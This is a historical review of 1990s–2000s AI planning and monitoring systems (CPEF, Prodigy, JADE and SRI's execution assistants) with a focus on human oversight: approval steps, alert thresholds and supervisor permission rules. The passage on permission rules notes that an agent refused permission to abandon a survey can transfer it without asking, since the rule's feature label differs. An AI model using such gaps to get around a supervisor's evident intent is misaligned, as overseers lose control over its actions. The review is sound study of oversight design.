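The offensive part of the plan centres on the breach, which is meant to weaken the enemy's air defences at one point until non-stealth aircraft can get through. Later missions depend on it. In the demonstration's scenario, bad weather over Sentani keeps many sorties from reaching their targets, so the commander's side extends its attacks west to Rockatoon sector, where the weather is somewhat better.

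At the keyboard, the episode goes like this:

1. The demonstrator types a command declaring that the task of breaching the defences has failed.
2. The Plan Manager continues tracking until it reaches the step that verifies the breach, which may take several minutes.
3. It sends a request to Plan Repair, which offers the user three options: ignore the problem, repair it automatically, or advise the repair.
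4. The demonstrator chooses to advise the repair. The planner displays the current advice, and the demonstrator selects two items: breach the defences in two places, and use Rockatoon for the second.
5. SIPE-2 works on the repair for several minutes while a window displays its progress.
6. The modified plan loads into the Plan Manager automatically.
7. The Plan Manager matches the new plan to the point that execution has reached, then continues tracking.

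The second step is surprising in a system meant to catch problems early. CPEF had already received word that the breach had failed, but it started no repair until its tracking reached the point in the plan where the breach's success mattered. A monitor started repair at once for an assumption such as the threat to the Kennedy, so the delay apparently applied only to failed tasks. In a real campaign, staff might still have been able to stop the next wave of aircraft from taking off during that delay.

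The episode also does not test CPEF's rule for aggregate failures, because the demonstrator declares the whole breach a failure with one command. The program therefore does not have to infer the failure from reports of individual missions.

#### What each option meant

The option to ignore the problem let a person overrule the program's finding that the plan needed repair. This could be sensible if the report was wrong, or if the breach fell short of the model's standard but was good enough for the next raid. Myers does not describe how CPEF would handle later missions that still depended on the breach.

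Automatic repair let SIPE-2 choose the repair method. This was the quickest option for the user, but it may have been a poor one here. The command that declared the failure included nothing about the weather, and the user had originally advised breaching the defences at Sentani. Without new guidance, SIPE-2 could reasonably have planned more attacks in the same bad weather.

The user could apply information the program lacked by choosing to advise the repair. Two short instructions directed the planner to another sector, and the user did not have to describe the weather or pick targets and aircraft. This is the demonstration's best example of the division of labour that SRI wanted, in which a person sets the direction and the program works out the missions.

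The example is still scripted. Someone had prepared both pieces of advice beforehand, and the demonstrator knew which to select. The knowledge base also limited the choice to a breach one sector wide, two sectors wide, or along the whole hostile border. A commander who wanted something else, such as postponing the breach until the weather cleared, would not have found it among the three options or these three kinds of breach.

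#### No step for approval

After choosing the advice, the user makes no further decisions. The instructions include no step for inspecting the repaired plan, comparing it with the old one or confirming that it should take effect. A user who disliked the repaired plan could change the advice again and start another repair, but only after the plan was loaded.

Choosing a direction gives a commander less control than approving a finished plan. Given the instruction "Open a second breach at Rockatoon", SIPE-2 still selects the targets there and determines what to do with the remaining missions over Sentani. A commander could agree with the instruction and still object to the resulting plan, for example because it cancels an attack that the army is counting on.

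Automatic loading kept the interval between planning and switching short because no one had to read a long plan first. This mattered because SIPE-2 based each repair on the state of the campaign at a particular moment. If a repair took five minutes and a review another ten, the Plan Manager would have had to fit the new plan to a campaign that had moved on by fifteen minutes.

However, CPEF was unusually well suited to waiting for a person's review, because it could keep tracking the unaffected parts of the old plan during a repair. A short review need not have stopped the campaign. The user had also just spent time choosing advice, which shows that SRI thought the situation allowed a person to take part. A fourth step on the screen, where the user could load the repair or send it back, would have fitted the existing design. It would have been harder to present several thousand nodes so that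 an officer could judge the change in time.

Loading a plan changed only the version that CPEF was tracking. People flew the missions, so somebody would still have had to issue new orders, and Myers does not describe how a repair would reach the tasking order. That step might have given a commander another chance to object, but it might also have left CPEF tracking the new plan while crews continued to fly the old one.

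#### The record left behind

When execution ends, a window summarises the run. Its entry for the breach names the failed goal, records that the user chose to repair with advice, and gives the result as "success". It doesn't list the advice or the missions that changed, so an officer reading it later would know that someone had intervened but not what they had asked for.

It is also unclear what success meant here. It could mean that SIPE-2 found a new plan, or that the simulated breach then worked. Even a successful breach would be little evidence of a good repair, because settings in the simulator determined how often missions succeeded.

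### When the commander decided first

In the June 1998 version, one change to the plan began with a commander's decision. During execution, an intelligence report indicates that SA-11s, a type of surface-to-air missile, may be in Sentani sector. The JFACC decides to attack the command and communications facilities that would support them. CPEF then repairs the running plan by adding missions for those attacks.

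The commander, not the program, supplies the tactical reasoning behind the decision. Nobody yet knows where the missiles are, but the facilities can be attacked almost immediately, and damaging them makes the missiles less effective wherever they are. The commander has weighed the uncertain report, chosen an indirect response and accepted its main purpose before the planner starts work.

In the failed breach, by comparison, CPEF asked the user to choose a response from a menu after the Plan Manager had reached a failed goal. The commander also specified more about the resulting missions in the order about the missiles. An officer who has ordered attacks on particular facilities can easily check whether the new plan includes them. It is harder to check a plan against an instruction to breach the defences in two places, because many sets of missions would satisfy it.

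Myers doesn't describe anyone approving the final missions in this case either. The commander might not have known, for instance, whether CPEF had weakened another attack to make room for the new ones. But a person with the authority to make the main choice had made it, whereas in the Kennedy repair an entry in the domain model determined it.

### Size and speed

SRI's figures come from different versions and measure different operations:

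| Operation or quantity | Figure | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a plan stored in the shared server | About 2,200 nodes | June 1998 |
| Depth of the plan | 17 levels | June 1998 and final |
| Generating a complete plan | Less than a minute | June 1998 |
| Finishing a plan after a person has guided the first levels | About 30 seconds | Final |
| Adding the patrol for the Kennedy | About a minute | Final |
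| Repairing the plan after the failed breach | Several minutes | Final |
| Storing one plan in the shared server | Close to 15 minutes | June 1998 |

Descriptions of CPEF also give plan depths of up to 25 levels and of more than 30. These figures need not conflict, since Myers says each phase of a campaign could take 10 to 35 levels. She adds that planning slowed significantly for deeper plans. The June plans were also kept smaller by leaving out the details of extending air superiority beyond the breach. The time of less than a minute was therefore for a shortened plan for part of a campaign.

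Both repairs took longer than generating the whole plan, but the times can't be fairly compared because SRI timed different tasks and did not replan from scratch after the same failures.

Sharing the result was the slowest operation. The JFACC programme had a common Plan Server, separate from CPEF's own, from which other programs and displays could obtain plans. Storing 2,200 nodes there took 15 minutes, so SRI had to load its plans beforehand for the June demonstration. In live use, the rest of the staff would have waited about 15 minutes for a repaired plan, and CPEF might have changed it again by then.

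The shared copy also left out much of what a reviewer would need. The translation kept the actions, their conditions and effects, and their order, but dropped the choice of operators, the advice that had influenced decisions, the alternative strategies and some of the recorded dependencies. An officer using the shared display could see that the plan contained a raid, but not which instruction had led to it or what the alternatives were.

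Other software could not easily fill the gap, because the shared format stored complex objects, such as the arguments of an action, as text strings that people could read but programs could not interpret. For example, CPEF could not use the format to pass part of a plan to INSPECT, a plan-checking program from the University of Southern California.

### What SRI had not tested

The demonstration shows that the components could revise a plan in response to a typed report of a change, but not whether the revised plan was good. SRI could not try CPEF in a real air campaign, and had built its own simulator, SIMFLEX, only as a stopgap because the programme's managers identified no suitable one. The June demonstration did not use SIMFLEX, mainly because time was limited.

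CPEF recorded execution times, types of failure and the repairs it started. This data was meant for experiments with SIMFLEX that SRI never ran.

CPEF also lacked a general measure of how good a plan was, so it could report that a repair satisfied the model, but not that the repair was better than leaving the plan alone. At the June demonstration, someone suggested adding measures that would let the planner improve a plan step by step. Myers agreed this would be valuable but said SRI would need military experts to help define the measures.

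Myers reports no study of users, which is the most important gap for human oversight. There is no evidence about how often officers would choose the right option from the menu, how long they would take, or whether they would notice a harmful change in a repaired plan. The demonstrator's success is little evidence on these questions, because the instructions supplied both the problem and the answer.

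The interface would have made a trial with officers difficult. Users dealt directly with the separate programs inside CPEF, and the demonstrator had to type expressions in the programming language Lisp to report events. SRI thought a completed system should have a single point of entry. Without one, the results of a trial would have depended on how well the officers coped with the software as much as on their judgement about the plan.

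### The guidance planned for the third year

SRI had left most of the work on user guidance until the third year. Users could already give advice about the kind of plan they wanted. The next step was advice about the process itself, which SRI divided into management advice, for directing the planning, and execution advice, for directing how people carried out the plan.

| Kind | Example | Intended use |
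|---|---|---|
| Management | Plan one sector's sorties down to the equipment | Avoid committing the same resources twice |
| Management | Produce three options for a breach | Let the commander weigh risk against resources |
| Management | Obtain new intelligence before planning a sector | Keep the planner from deciding too early |
| Execution | Attack two named targets on the next raid | Add goals to a running plan |
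| Execution | Delay every mission in a sector by 24 hours | Restrict how the plan may develop |

The request for three options would have been particularly useful after the failed breach. The menu in the demonstration offered three ways to respond, but each would produce only one repaired plan. With several repaired plans to compare, a commander could have chosen the plan itself as well as the way to respond.

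SRI also wanted to involve users when the planner lacked information. The program would show the possible cases, and the user would choose which ones deserved a separate plan. For example, if the carrier could face attack from several bases, an officer might request plans for only the two most likely. Users would have helped choose the plan's assumptions this way before events showed whether they were right.

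None of Myers's examples would have required CPEF to get approval before installing a repair. An instruction such as "ask me before cancelling any mission whose crew has taken off" would have fitted the idea of management advice. It is impossible to tell whether SRI would have added one, since the project ended after 20 months with this work barely begun.

### Why the work stopped

Myers writes that others came to regard CPEF as a planning project because it could produce the plans the programme needed for its demonstrations. SRI had intended the project to be about managing a plan over its whole life. The second phase concentrated on creating a single plan and, in SRI's view, almost entirely neglected execution. The organisers added mid-execution changes only weeks before the June demonstration.

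Preparing for demonstrations also took time from research. SRI supplied all the plans in the shared server, linked CPEF to another company's planning framework, and did much of the travel and documentation expected of a larger project. The specifications for the link were not final until just before the event, and SRI could not run the full system at its own site until the preceding weekend. The team had to do much of the debugging at the demonstration site.

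This is the contractor's side, and it naturally puts much of the blame on the programme, but it explains an imbalance in the results. SRI put its effort into making a sequence of events work for a demonstration, and had little time left to test how the system behaved when events departed from that sequence.

The programme's managers had another reason for ending the work. McCorry and Morse explain in *Bringing Control Theory to C2* that other military programmes were already applying AI planning to air operations, while DARPA was supposed to pursue more radical ideas. In the winter of 1998 DARPA therefore replaced the planning effort with research on control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. McCorry and Morse do not describe the decision as a judgment on CPEF, and neither does Myers.

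The new research repeatedly addressed the problem of plans that change too much. According to DARPA's budget request, the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001), pushing each part of the command process towards shorter timelines had made "dynamic instabilities in the decision loop" the key challenge. Revising plans faster could itself unsettle a campaign. One proposed controller would apply a test that CPEF lacked, comparing each new plan with the last and rejecting a large change that promised only a modest improvement.

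The new method still required human judgement. To weigh improvement against disruption, a controller needed numerical values for targets and for aircraft that might be lost. McCorry and Morse admitted that these values were notoriously hard to assign, and that nobody had yet settled who would supply them or how to derive them from a commander's intent.

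## Prodigy: monitoring the reasons for a plan and advising a human planner

CPEF monitored for events that would stop its plan from working. Prodigy, a planning and learning program from Carnegie Mellon University, could also monitor for events that would make a different plan better. In a separate project, researchers linked Prodigy to a tool for military deployment planners, where it could suggest changes to a plan but not make them.

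*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) addresses changes that happen while a planner is still working. Planning a large military operation can take hours or days, and some facts behind the early choices may no longer hold by the end. But a planner can't practically check every fact it has stored, and a plan that changed with every piece of new information would never stabilize. Veloso and colleagues therefore had Prodigy monitor only the facts that had influenced its decisions.

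### Recording why the planner chose

Prodigy has to choose an action for a goal and the objects to use in it, such as a particular truck. It also has to work out which new goals the action creates. The state of the world affects all these decisions. For example, a planner would reasonably prefer an action whose preconditions all hold already over one with none that hold.

The reasons for such decisions make up the plan's rationale. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) reviews the subject in terms of causality, dependencies and decisions. O-Plan's tables recorded dependencies between steps. Prodigy's monitors also drew on the record of decisions, including the options Prodigy had rejected.

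A plan-based monitor watches a fact that affects the current plan. Researchers had used this kind of monitoring during execution since the early 1970s. The new element was the alternative-based monitor, which watches a fact that helped to rule out another option. Each class has three types:

- A subgoal monitor covers an ordinary precondition, which the planner could make true by adding actions.
- A usability-condition monitor covers a condition outside the planner's control, such as the weather.
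- A quantified-condition monitor covers the membership of a set. If an action requires every package in Pittsburgh to be on a truck, the planner needs to know when another package arrives.

When a relevant fact changes, the monitor "fires" and suggests a change to the plan. The planner can add goals and the steps to reach them, remove steps it no longer needs, or switch to an alternative it had set aside.

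| Type of monitor | Change affecting the current plan | Suggestion | Change affecting an alternative (suggestion: jump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | A true condition becomes false | Add or jump | A false condition becomes true |
| Subgoal | A false condition becomes true | Cut | – |
| Usability condition | A true condition becomes false | Jump | A false condition becomes true |
| Quantified condition | The set grows | Add or jump | The set shrinks |
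| Quantified condition | The set shrinks | Cut | – |

In the full design, before acting on a suggestion, the planner decides whether the new information justifies altering the plan and, if so, how. Veloso and colleagues had not yet built this deliberation step and considered it a particularly critical question for later work. In the version they tested, a monitor on a rejected alternative apparently triggered a switch without deliberation. Prodigy generated a rule that redirected its search to that alternative.

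### Fog in Pittsburgh, clear weather in Washington

Veloso and colleagues give the example of a helicopter that can land in a city only if the weather there is clear. If the planner prefers to land in Washington but the weather there is bad, it chooses Pittsburgh instead and creates a monitor for each city.

If fog then closes Pittsburgh, the plan-based monitor signals a threat. Adding steps would not help because Prodigy has no action that clears fog, so the monitor suggests a jump to another option. If Washington is still unusable, the planner needs a third landing place.

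Suppose that Pittsburgh stays clear and the weather in Washington improves. The alternative-based monitor signals an opportunity, even though nothing is wrong with the current plan. The planner can then revisit its earlier decision and choose Washington. CPEF's assumption monitors, which covered only facts that the chosen plan relied on, were not designed to detect this kind of change.

Missing the threat is usually the more serious error, because a planner that misses the fog in Pittsburgh produces a plan nobody can carry out. If it misses the clear weather in Washington, it still has a workable plan.

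### What the experiments tested

Veloso and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. The main one used an artificial problem in which the planner had to reach a goal, g₁, through a chain of other goals. Action O₁ achieves g₁ but requires g₂, O₂ achieves g₂ but requires g₃, and so on for n actions. One further action, with no preconditions, starts the chain. Each of the n actions also uses an object x and requires a fact about it, a(x). At the start, only a(x₁) is true, so Prodigy would normally use x₁ throughout. With n = 3, the plan is O₄, O₃, O₂, O₁.

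During planning, the experimenters made g₂ and a(x₂) true, so that O₁ could use x₂ to reach the goal in a single step. They varied n from 1 to 30, gave Prodigy two objects to choose from, and introduced the change after 0, 10 or 20 planning steps. Planning time increased with n when nothing changed, but when the monitors fired, Prodigy switched to the shorter plan and finished sooner. Later changes saved less time because Prodigy had already done more of the planning.

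This shows that the mechanism worked, but it does not isolate the benefit of monitoring rejected alternatives. Because a(x₁) was true from the start, O₁ could also have reached the goal in one step with the original object once g₂ became true. A plan-based monitor on g₂ could have led Prodigy to an equally short plan by cutting the unnecessary steps.

A second test used a threat. Both supporting facts were true at first, and Prodigy had no action that could restore either. The experimenters then deleted a(x₁). With monitoring, Prodigy switched to x₂ and produced a correct plan, but without monitoring the finished plan was faulty.

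The third test came from air campaign planning. The goal was to make a river impassable by destroying every crossing that enabled troop movements. When a new crossing appeared, Prodigy added a goal to destroy it, and when a crossing went out of use, Prodigy removed the planning for it. This test shows a practical use of a quantified-condition monitor, but for the current plan rather than a rejected one. Veloso and colleagues give no planning times for the second and third tests.

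### When a better plan is worth the switch

Monitoring rejected alternatives takes extra sensing. Veloso and colleagues found that this added no significant overhead in their simple experiments, but they expected the overhead to matter more with many monitors and were working on ways to prioritise the monitors. Their main experiment offered only two objects to choose from, so it was a poor guide to planning problems with dozens of rejected options. Dannenhauer and Cox later linked rationale-based monitors to a hierarchical planner and a perception system, so that the plan helped determine which changes the system looked for.

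More monitors also give a planner more occasions to reopen settled decisions. Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts, and the reasons for rejecting its alternatives depend on another 80. Each fact has a 1% chance of triggering its monitor in the next hour, independently of the others. If the planner monitors only the plan's own 20 facts, the chance of at least one interruption in that hour is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If it monitors all 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

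Many of these interruptions would not justify a change. Doyle (1996), in *Toward Rational Planning and Replanning*, proposes revising part of a plan only if finding and revising that part has a higher expected utility than using the original plan. Expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The helicopter example shows what such a test would involve. Suppose that landing in Washington would save 40 minutes if the weather stays clear, but lose 60 minutes if the fog returns and the helicopter has to divert. Changing the plan takes 15 minutes. If p is the probability that the weather stays clear, the expected saving in minutes is:

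40p − 60(1 − p) − 15 = 100p − 75

The switch is worthwhile only if p is above 0.75. A monitor that fires as soon as the sky clears provides no estimate of p. Boutilier's objection about temporary failures also applies to temporary opportunities.

Prodigy could not have done this calculation in 1998, because its planning ignored differences in the cost of actions. An alternative could look better simply because more of its preconditions now held. The published algorithm did not require a minimum improvement before each jump to an alternative, even if the weather in Washington kept changing.

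An unnecessary jump to an alternative mostly wastes planning time if it happens before execution, but during execution it could redirect crews who had already begun to prepare. It would therefore make sense to monitor the current plan's essential conditions throughout, but to monitor a rejected alternative only if switching to it would bring a substantial benefit. As execution approached, the planner could require a larger benefit before reconsidering the choice.

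### Suggestions for deployment planners

The designers could have left the deliberation step to a person instead of building it into the program. Prodigy's other military project did leave it to a person, although its suggestions came from a different source.

The project concerned force deployment plans, which list the units an operation needs and when and where they should move. Military planners often start from an old plan, and ForMAT (the Force Management and Analysis Tool) helped them find and adapt one. ForMAT was developed at the MITRE Corporation and later at BBN Technologies. *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning* (Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox, 1997) describes an experiment that linked ForMAT to Prodigy/Analogy, a version of Prodigy that stored the reasons for its plans and used them when adapting those plans to new problems. ForMAT also had a record of the reasons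 behind its users' plans, because the users specified objectives and linked them together.

The experiment grew into the Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE), which added a fast database from the University of Maryland. By 1999, according to Mulvehill and Caroli, in *JADE*, its library held 33 deployment plans and 431 force modules, which are groups of units with their supplies and support. A planner used it roughly as follows:

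1. The planner enters the mission guidance, or JADE obtains it from another program. The guidance includes goals such as disaster relief.
2. ForMAT passes the goals and information about the situation to Prodigy.
3. Prodigy suggests similar past plans or force modules, and the screen also displays reminders about adapting them.
4. The planner drags each suggestion from the "new" folder to one marked "accepted", "rejected" or "ignored".
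5. If the planner accepts a suggestion about forces, JADE searches for suitable modules. The planner chooses one and drags it to a destination on a map.

*Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)* (Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager, 2001) shows a screen from the planning of relief for Honduras after Hurricane Mitch. One suggestion on the screen was to change the ports and destinations in a reused plan to places in or near Honduras. Others were to copy, create or modify a force module for each goal, such as providing temporary bridges. The suggestions resemble items on a checklist, and the human planner still had to decide which engineers to send.

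Prodigy could have generated the entire deployment plan, but its designers limited it to suggestions and left the final decision to the user. Each choice was small enough for the user to review when it arose. In CPEF's repairs, a person might choose the general direction and then receive a whole revised plan.

The suggestions described in the two JADE reports came from the mission's goals, the library and the rules for adapting old plans. Neither report mentions a suggestion that arose because a rejected alternative had become feasible. Such suggestions could have gone into the same "new" folder, where the planner could decide whether the opportunity was worth the disruption. But if every monitor that fired had produced one, planners might have received too many alerts, a problem that Wilkins and colleagues later tried to limit at SRI.

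JADE would also have needed to record why a user rejected a suggestion. Suppose a planner rejects a battalion because its equipment is under repair. If the program records only the rejection, it has no fact to monitor and can't suggest the battalion again when the repairs are finished. The reports describe a folder for rejected suggestions, but no step in which the user gives a reason.

#### What happened when people used it

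Combining human and machine planning proved difficult. Cox and Veloso (1997) found that people and programs plan in different ways, and that displaying the plan and the planning process was complex but necessary. Later trials of JADE confirmed this difficulty. Mulvehill and colleagues report that many users were puzzled about how to reuse old plans, and that the developers had overestimated the typical user's skill at deployment planning. Users also found the search screen too complicated. They liked being able to accept a suggestion and have it start a search automatically, which narrowed the options but left the choice to them.

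JADE's developers said a military planner could build a preliminary deployment plan in less than an hour instead of the usual days or weeks. This is weak evidence for the value of Prodigy's advice, because reusing a ready-made force module saves time even without suggestions, and Mulvehill and colleagues report no comparison of planners working with and without Prodigy's suggestions. They also do not report how many suggestions users accepted or how often a rejected suggestion would have improved the plan.

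JADE got further into military use than CPEF. In an exercise in December 1999, a trained operator used it on a Navy ship to edit a deployment plan when other tools had problems. At the Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment in 2000, evaluators found that JADE met their measures for several core abilities, including building a plan on a map with the help of suggestions. Its technical rating was "blue", meaning ready for use, but its rating from the military users' point of view and its overall rating were both "yellow", meaning undecided. The main weakness was in editing the fine details of a plan, which the developers had originally left to other tools.

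## SRI's later assistants: when to interrupt a person and when to require permission

JADE's users received suggestions while building a plan at a screen. Once a plan is running, the person in charge may be busy with something else when a problem comes up, and may start ignoring a program that interrupts too often. CPEF's engineers fixed the response to each violated assumption in advance, and the project ended before SRI built the guidance that would have given users more say. Two SRI projects of the early 2000s addressed these problems. One estimated whether news was worth an interruption, and the other let a supervisor write rules about which decisions a program had to refer to a person.

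### What came from CPEF

Some of this work built directly on CPEF. Myers reports that Pauline Berry of SRI and Brian Drabble, who had worked on O-Plan, were developing a system on top of CPEF to manage intelligence and reconnaissance. In DARPA's Small Unit Operations programme, which concerned soldiers and vehicles fighting in small, dispersed groups, SRI was basing its monitoring and execution tools on CPEF modules.

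The first execution assistants, programs that follow a running plan and alert the person responsible for it, came out of the Small Unit Operations work. In an article first published in 2003, Wilkins and colleagues say that their system builds specifically on CPEF's ideas about indirect execution. The assistants also used PRS and the Act language, but SRI had developed both before CPEF. One internal component shares the name SimFlex with CPEF's simulator, but instead defines what carrying out each kind of mission involves.

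The army assistant alerted an officer, who decided what to do. It did not adopt CPEF's automatic repair. Wilkins and colleagues give three reasons: users were unwilling to hand decisions to a machine, mistakes could cost lives, and useful alerts might build trust for later automation.

### Eight kinds of alert

Wilkins and colleagues sorted the possible alerts into eight categories, meant to apply in any field where a team shares a plan.

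| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan's requirements are violated | A unit is late or out of position |
| A standing policy is violated | A robot's battery is running low |
| A new opportunity appears | An unexpected target comes into view |
| An adversary is active | Hostile vehicles use a route that the plan says to watch |
| The program predicts a violation, opportunity or hostile act | A robot is falling so far behind that it will miss its deadline |
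| A contingency plan applies | An event triggers a branch that the planners had prepared |
| The system has a problem | Sensor data stops arriving |
| A reporting requirement applies | A robot sees a fire while doing another task |

The categories generally need different detection methods. For example, friendly units broadcast precise satellite positions, whereas information about an enemy comes from combining uncertain sensor readings.

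The opportunity category covers the kind of change that Prodigy's monitors on rejected alternatives could detect. Wilkins and colleagues proposed alerting the user to an opportunity and letting them decide whether it justified a new plan. But none of the army assistant's 13 alert types was specifically for opportunities, so SRI did not test this proposal.

### The value of an alert

Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information, which is how useful a fact is for making a decision, from the value of an alert, which is how useful it is to draw someone's attention to that fact now, after allowing for the disruption of interrupting them.

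The two values would be the same for a person with unlimited attention. In practice, they usually rise and fall together, but not always. An officer under attack may be better off not hearing yet about a delay elsewhere, even if the delay matters. An officer who learned yesterday that a bridge was down may still need a reminder just before sending a convoy across it.

Decision theory can calculate the value of information, but only from a complete list of choices, their outcomes and the worth of each outcome. Wilkins and colleagues thought such a list impossible for a military operation, where a commander might even care how the international media would report an action. With advice from military experts, they instead wrote rules of thumb that sorted each potential alert into one of a few classes. The assistant either withheld the alert or sent it at one of four priority levels, the highest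 being "flash".

Ideally, these rules would have taken account of what the officer already knew and how busy they were. The assistant could measure neither. It had only a history of recent events and alerts, and some general features of the situation, such as the pace of operations. The army version used these default settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 30 seconds | The assistant ignores shorter delays |
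| Distance out of position | 150 metres | It ignores smaller errors |
| Repeat interval, enemy units | 90 seconds | It does not repeat the same type of alert about the same units sooner |
| Repeat interval, friendly units | 120 seconds | As above |
| Expiry | 12 minutes | An older alert is no longer a reason to withhold a new one |

Suppose the assistant reports hostile vehicles near a platoon at 08:00. It will not repeat that alert before 08:01:30. Between 08:01:30 and 08:12, it alerts the officer again only if the hostile force has come significantly closer or grown significantly stronger. From 08:12, the assistant disregards the first alert, because the officer may have forgotten it.

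This method assumes that the officer has taken in every alert the assistant has sent, which is most likely to be wrong when the officer is busiest. An officer who misses the 08:00 message while under fire may wait 12 minutes for a reminder about a threat that has not changed.

For a tightly coordinated mission, the plan might reduce the 30 seconds to 10, because a short delay would matter more.

### Fitting alerts to the mission

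Whether a squad has arrived depends on its task, so good thresholds were not enough. If a squad of ten is sent to observe a valley, one soldier at the destination may be enough, but an attack may need all ten. The squad's average position can also mislead, because when the soldiers are following a road around a wide curve, it may be a point where none of them is standing. SRI therefore wrote separate checks for different kinds of mission. It identified 62 kinds and implemented checks for 37 of them.

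The checks covered only time and place. If a unit arrived on time but had lost too many soldiers to carry out its task, the assistant would not warn that the mission might fail.

Friendly fire alerts needed a special rule, because an alert whenever two friendly units came within weapons range of each other would have produced far too many messages. The assistant therefore used the boundaries that an army plan assigns to each unit. It gave no alert while both units stayed inside their own boundaries, but sent one if either strayed into the other's area and within weapons range. This rule missed some risks, such as a unit inside its own boundary but facing the wrong way.

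The assistant also checked requests for artillery or other fire. If friendly troops were too close to the target, it warned the requesting officer and asked for confirmation before passing the request on.

### What the experts judged

SRI tested the army assistants on a simulated 13.5-hour operation. A script supplied a few dozen reports for the first 12 hours, and a detailed military simulator generated the last 90 minutes. In those 90 minutes, the assistant received more than 45,000 events, and a first filter passed on 13,000 of them for comparison with the plan.

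| Level of command | People and vehicles | Missions in plan | Alerts | Flash alerts | Average interval in last 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 400 to 600 | 41 | 78 | 26 | 74 seconds |
| Company | About 100 | 11 | 36 | 14 | 2.5 minutes |
| Platoon | About 30 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 13 minutes |

The battalion total covers the whole operation, but all except five of those alerts came in the last 90 minutes. The experts thought less than 10% of alerts were too low in value to send, and none of these were flash alerts. Alerts appeared within two seconds of the relevant report, well within the five seconds users had required.

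The result is good evidence that the assistant could reduce many reports to a short list that experts found mostly relevant. Wilkins and colleagues contrast it with the children's intensive care unit where 86% of alarms were false, but the 10% is not simply a lower rate of false alarms, because an alert can be true and still not be worth sending.

The evidence about missed alerts is much weaker. SRI and its experts concluded that the assistant had reported all the important situations, and SRI had deliberately preferred extra alerts to missed ones. But Wilkins and colleagues do not describe a separate list of situations, prepared beforehand, for counting misses. The main evaluators were also the project's primary collaborators, so they might have overlooked the same dangers as the designers.

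The test also did not measure how much alerts disrupt an officer's work, which was the reason for distinguishing the value of an alert from the value of information. Experts judged the messages, but Wilkins and colleagues report no trial in which officers commanded a battle while receiving them. They had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would impair an officer's performance or lead the officer to switch the assistant off. The test therefore does not show whether a battalion officer could keep up with one alert every 74 seconds or would begin to skip them.

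### Robots that received their own alerts

SRI took about one person-week to adapt the army assistant for teams of unmanned ground and air vehicles. Each robot ran its own assistant, which sent alerts to the robot's control program as well as to a human operator.

The robot's control program and its operator needed alerts at different times. If a robot loses sight of a target it is pursuing, the control program needs an alert at once so that it can start searching. The operator may not need one unless the search fails, so an adjustable delay on the operator's alert gave the robot time to find the target again. If the robot kept searching without success, another alert went to the control program and only "possibly" to the operator. Under a stored policy, this alert made the robot drop the pursuit and return to its earlier patrol.

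The same monitoring framework was used in one setting where an officer decided on every change of plan and in another where a robot could change its own plan. SRI tested the robot version in simulation and with two real robots pursuing two others. Wilkins and colleagues report that it detected all the important situations and helped operators find faults quickly, but they give no counts of alerts or errors.

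SRI later applied the framework to military airlift. *Execution Monitoring and Replanning with Incremental and Collaborative Scheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2005) describes flight managers who had too much data to check and tended to fix each problem without considering its wider effects. According to *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling*, the new assistant combined SRI's monitoring with a scheduling tool that could work out how a change to one mission would affect others. The assistant could then follow an alert with a proposed correction, which the army assistant had not offered.

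### Rules written by the person in charge

The second project added ways for a supervisor to restrict agents, meaning programs that could already complete their tasks without help. *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a framework in which a person sets policies that influence agents while they work. Karen Myers had led CPEF, and both CPEF and the framework used PRS. But the framework had its own DARPA contract, and the two papers that explain its rules in detail do not cite CPEF. It is more a second attempt at the user guidance planned for CPEF than a reuse of the program.

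The test case was a simulated hurricane in Central America. Each agent controlled a truck or helicopter that surveyed roads and bridges, found out what towns needed, and sometimes helped with medical emergencies. One supervisor could not direct every vehicle, so the agents were free to act unless a rule applied. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, define two kinds of restriction:

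- A permission requirement makes an agent get approval before a certain kind of action, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3.
- A consultation requirement makes an agent leave a certain choice to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base.

Each rule states the situation in which it applies. The situation can include the agent's beliefs about the world, the goal it is pursuing and the actions it has under way. A permission rule then describes the restricted action by its features, which are labels that engineers have attached to the agent's stored plans. The instruction to seek permission before abandoning surveys requested by the operations manager looks like this in outline:

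| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | The agent's goal is a survey that the operations manager requested |
| Restricted action | Any plan with the feature "Abandon" |
| Further condition | The current task is a survey |

A consultation rule specifies a choice instead of an action. For example, a rule might apply when the agent is in radio contact and specify the location of a staging base as the choice.

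The agent applies permission rules just before it acts:

1. It finds the stored plans that fit the situation and ranks them.
2. It compares the highest-ranked plan with the permission rules.
3. If a rule applies, it asks the supervisor.
4. If the supervisor refuses, it moves to the next plan and repeats the check, until it finds a plan it may use or runs out of plans.

Suppose a truck finds the road to a village flooded, and its highest-ranked plan is to abandon the survey. The supervisor refuses, hoping the truck will wait for the water to fall. The refusal rules out that plan but doesn't convey the reason, so the truck's next plan might be to transfer the survey back to the program that assigns tasks. The truck can do this without asking, because "Transfer" is a different feature from "Abandon".

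### When rules conflict

Myers and Morley (2002) state in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* that permission and consultation rules cannot conflict. This is probably because these rules only add occasions when the agent must ask. If two of them cover the same action, the agent still only has to ask.

Conflicts can arise between strategy preferences, which recommend how an agent should do its work. One preference might favour a plan that another rejects. The 2001 system put the rules in order, and the higher one prevailed. The 2002 version gave each preference q a weight w(q) and scored each possible plan p:

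score(p) = sum of w(q) for the preferences that p satisfies − sum of w(q) for those it violates

Suppose a preference with weight 5 favours responding to medical emergencies, and another with weight 3 opposes interrupting surveys. Interrupting a survey to respond scores 5 − 3 = 2, and ignoring the emergency scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the agent responds. If the supervisor adds another preference with weight 3 against interrupting, responding scores 5 − 6 = −1 and ignoring the emergency scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the agent ignores it. The supervisor may not have intended two minor preferences to outweigh the major one.

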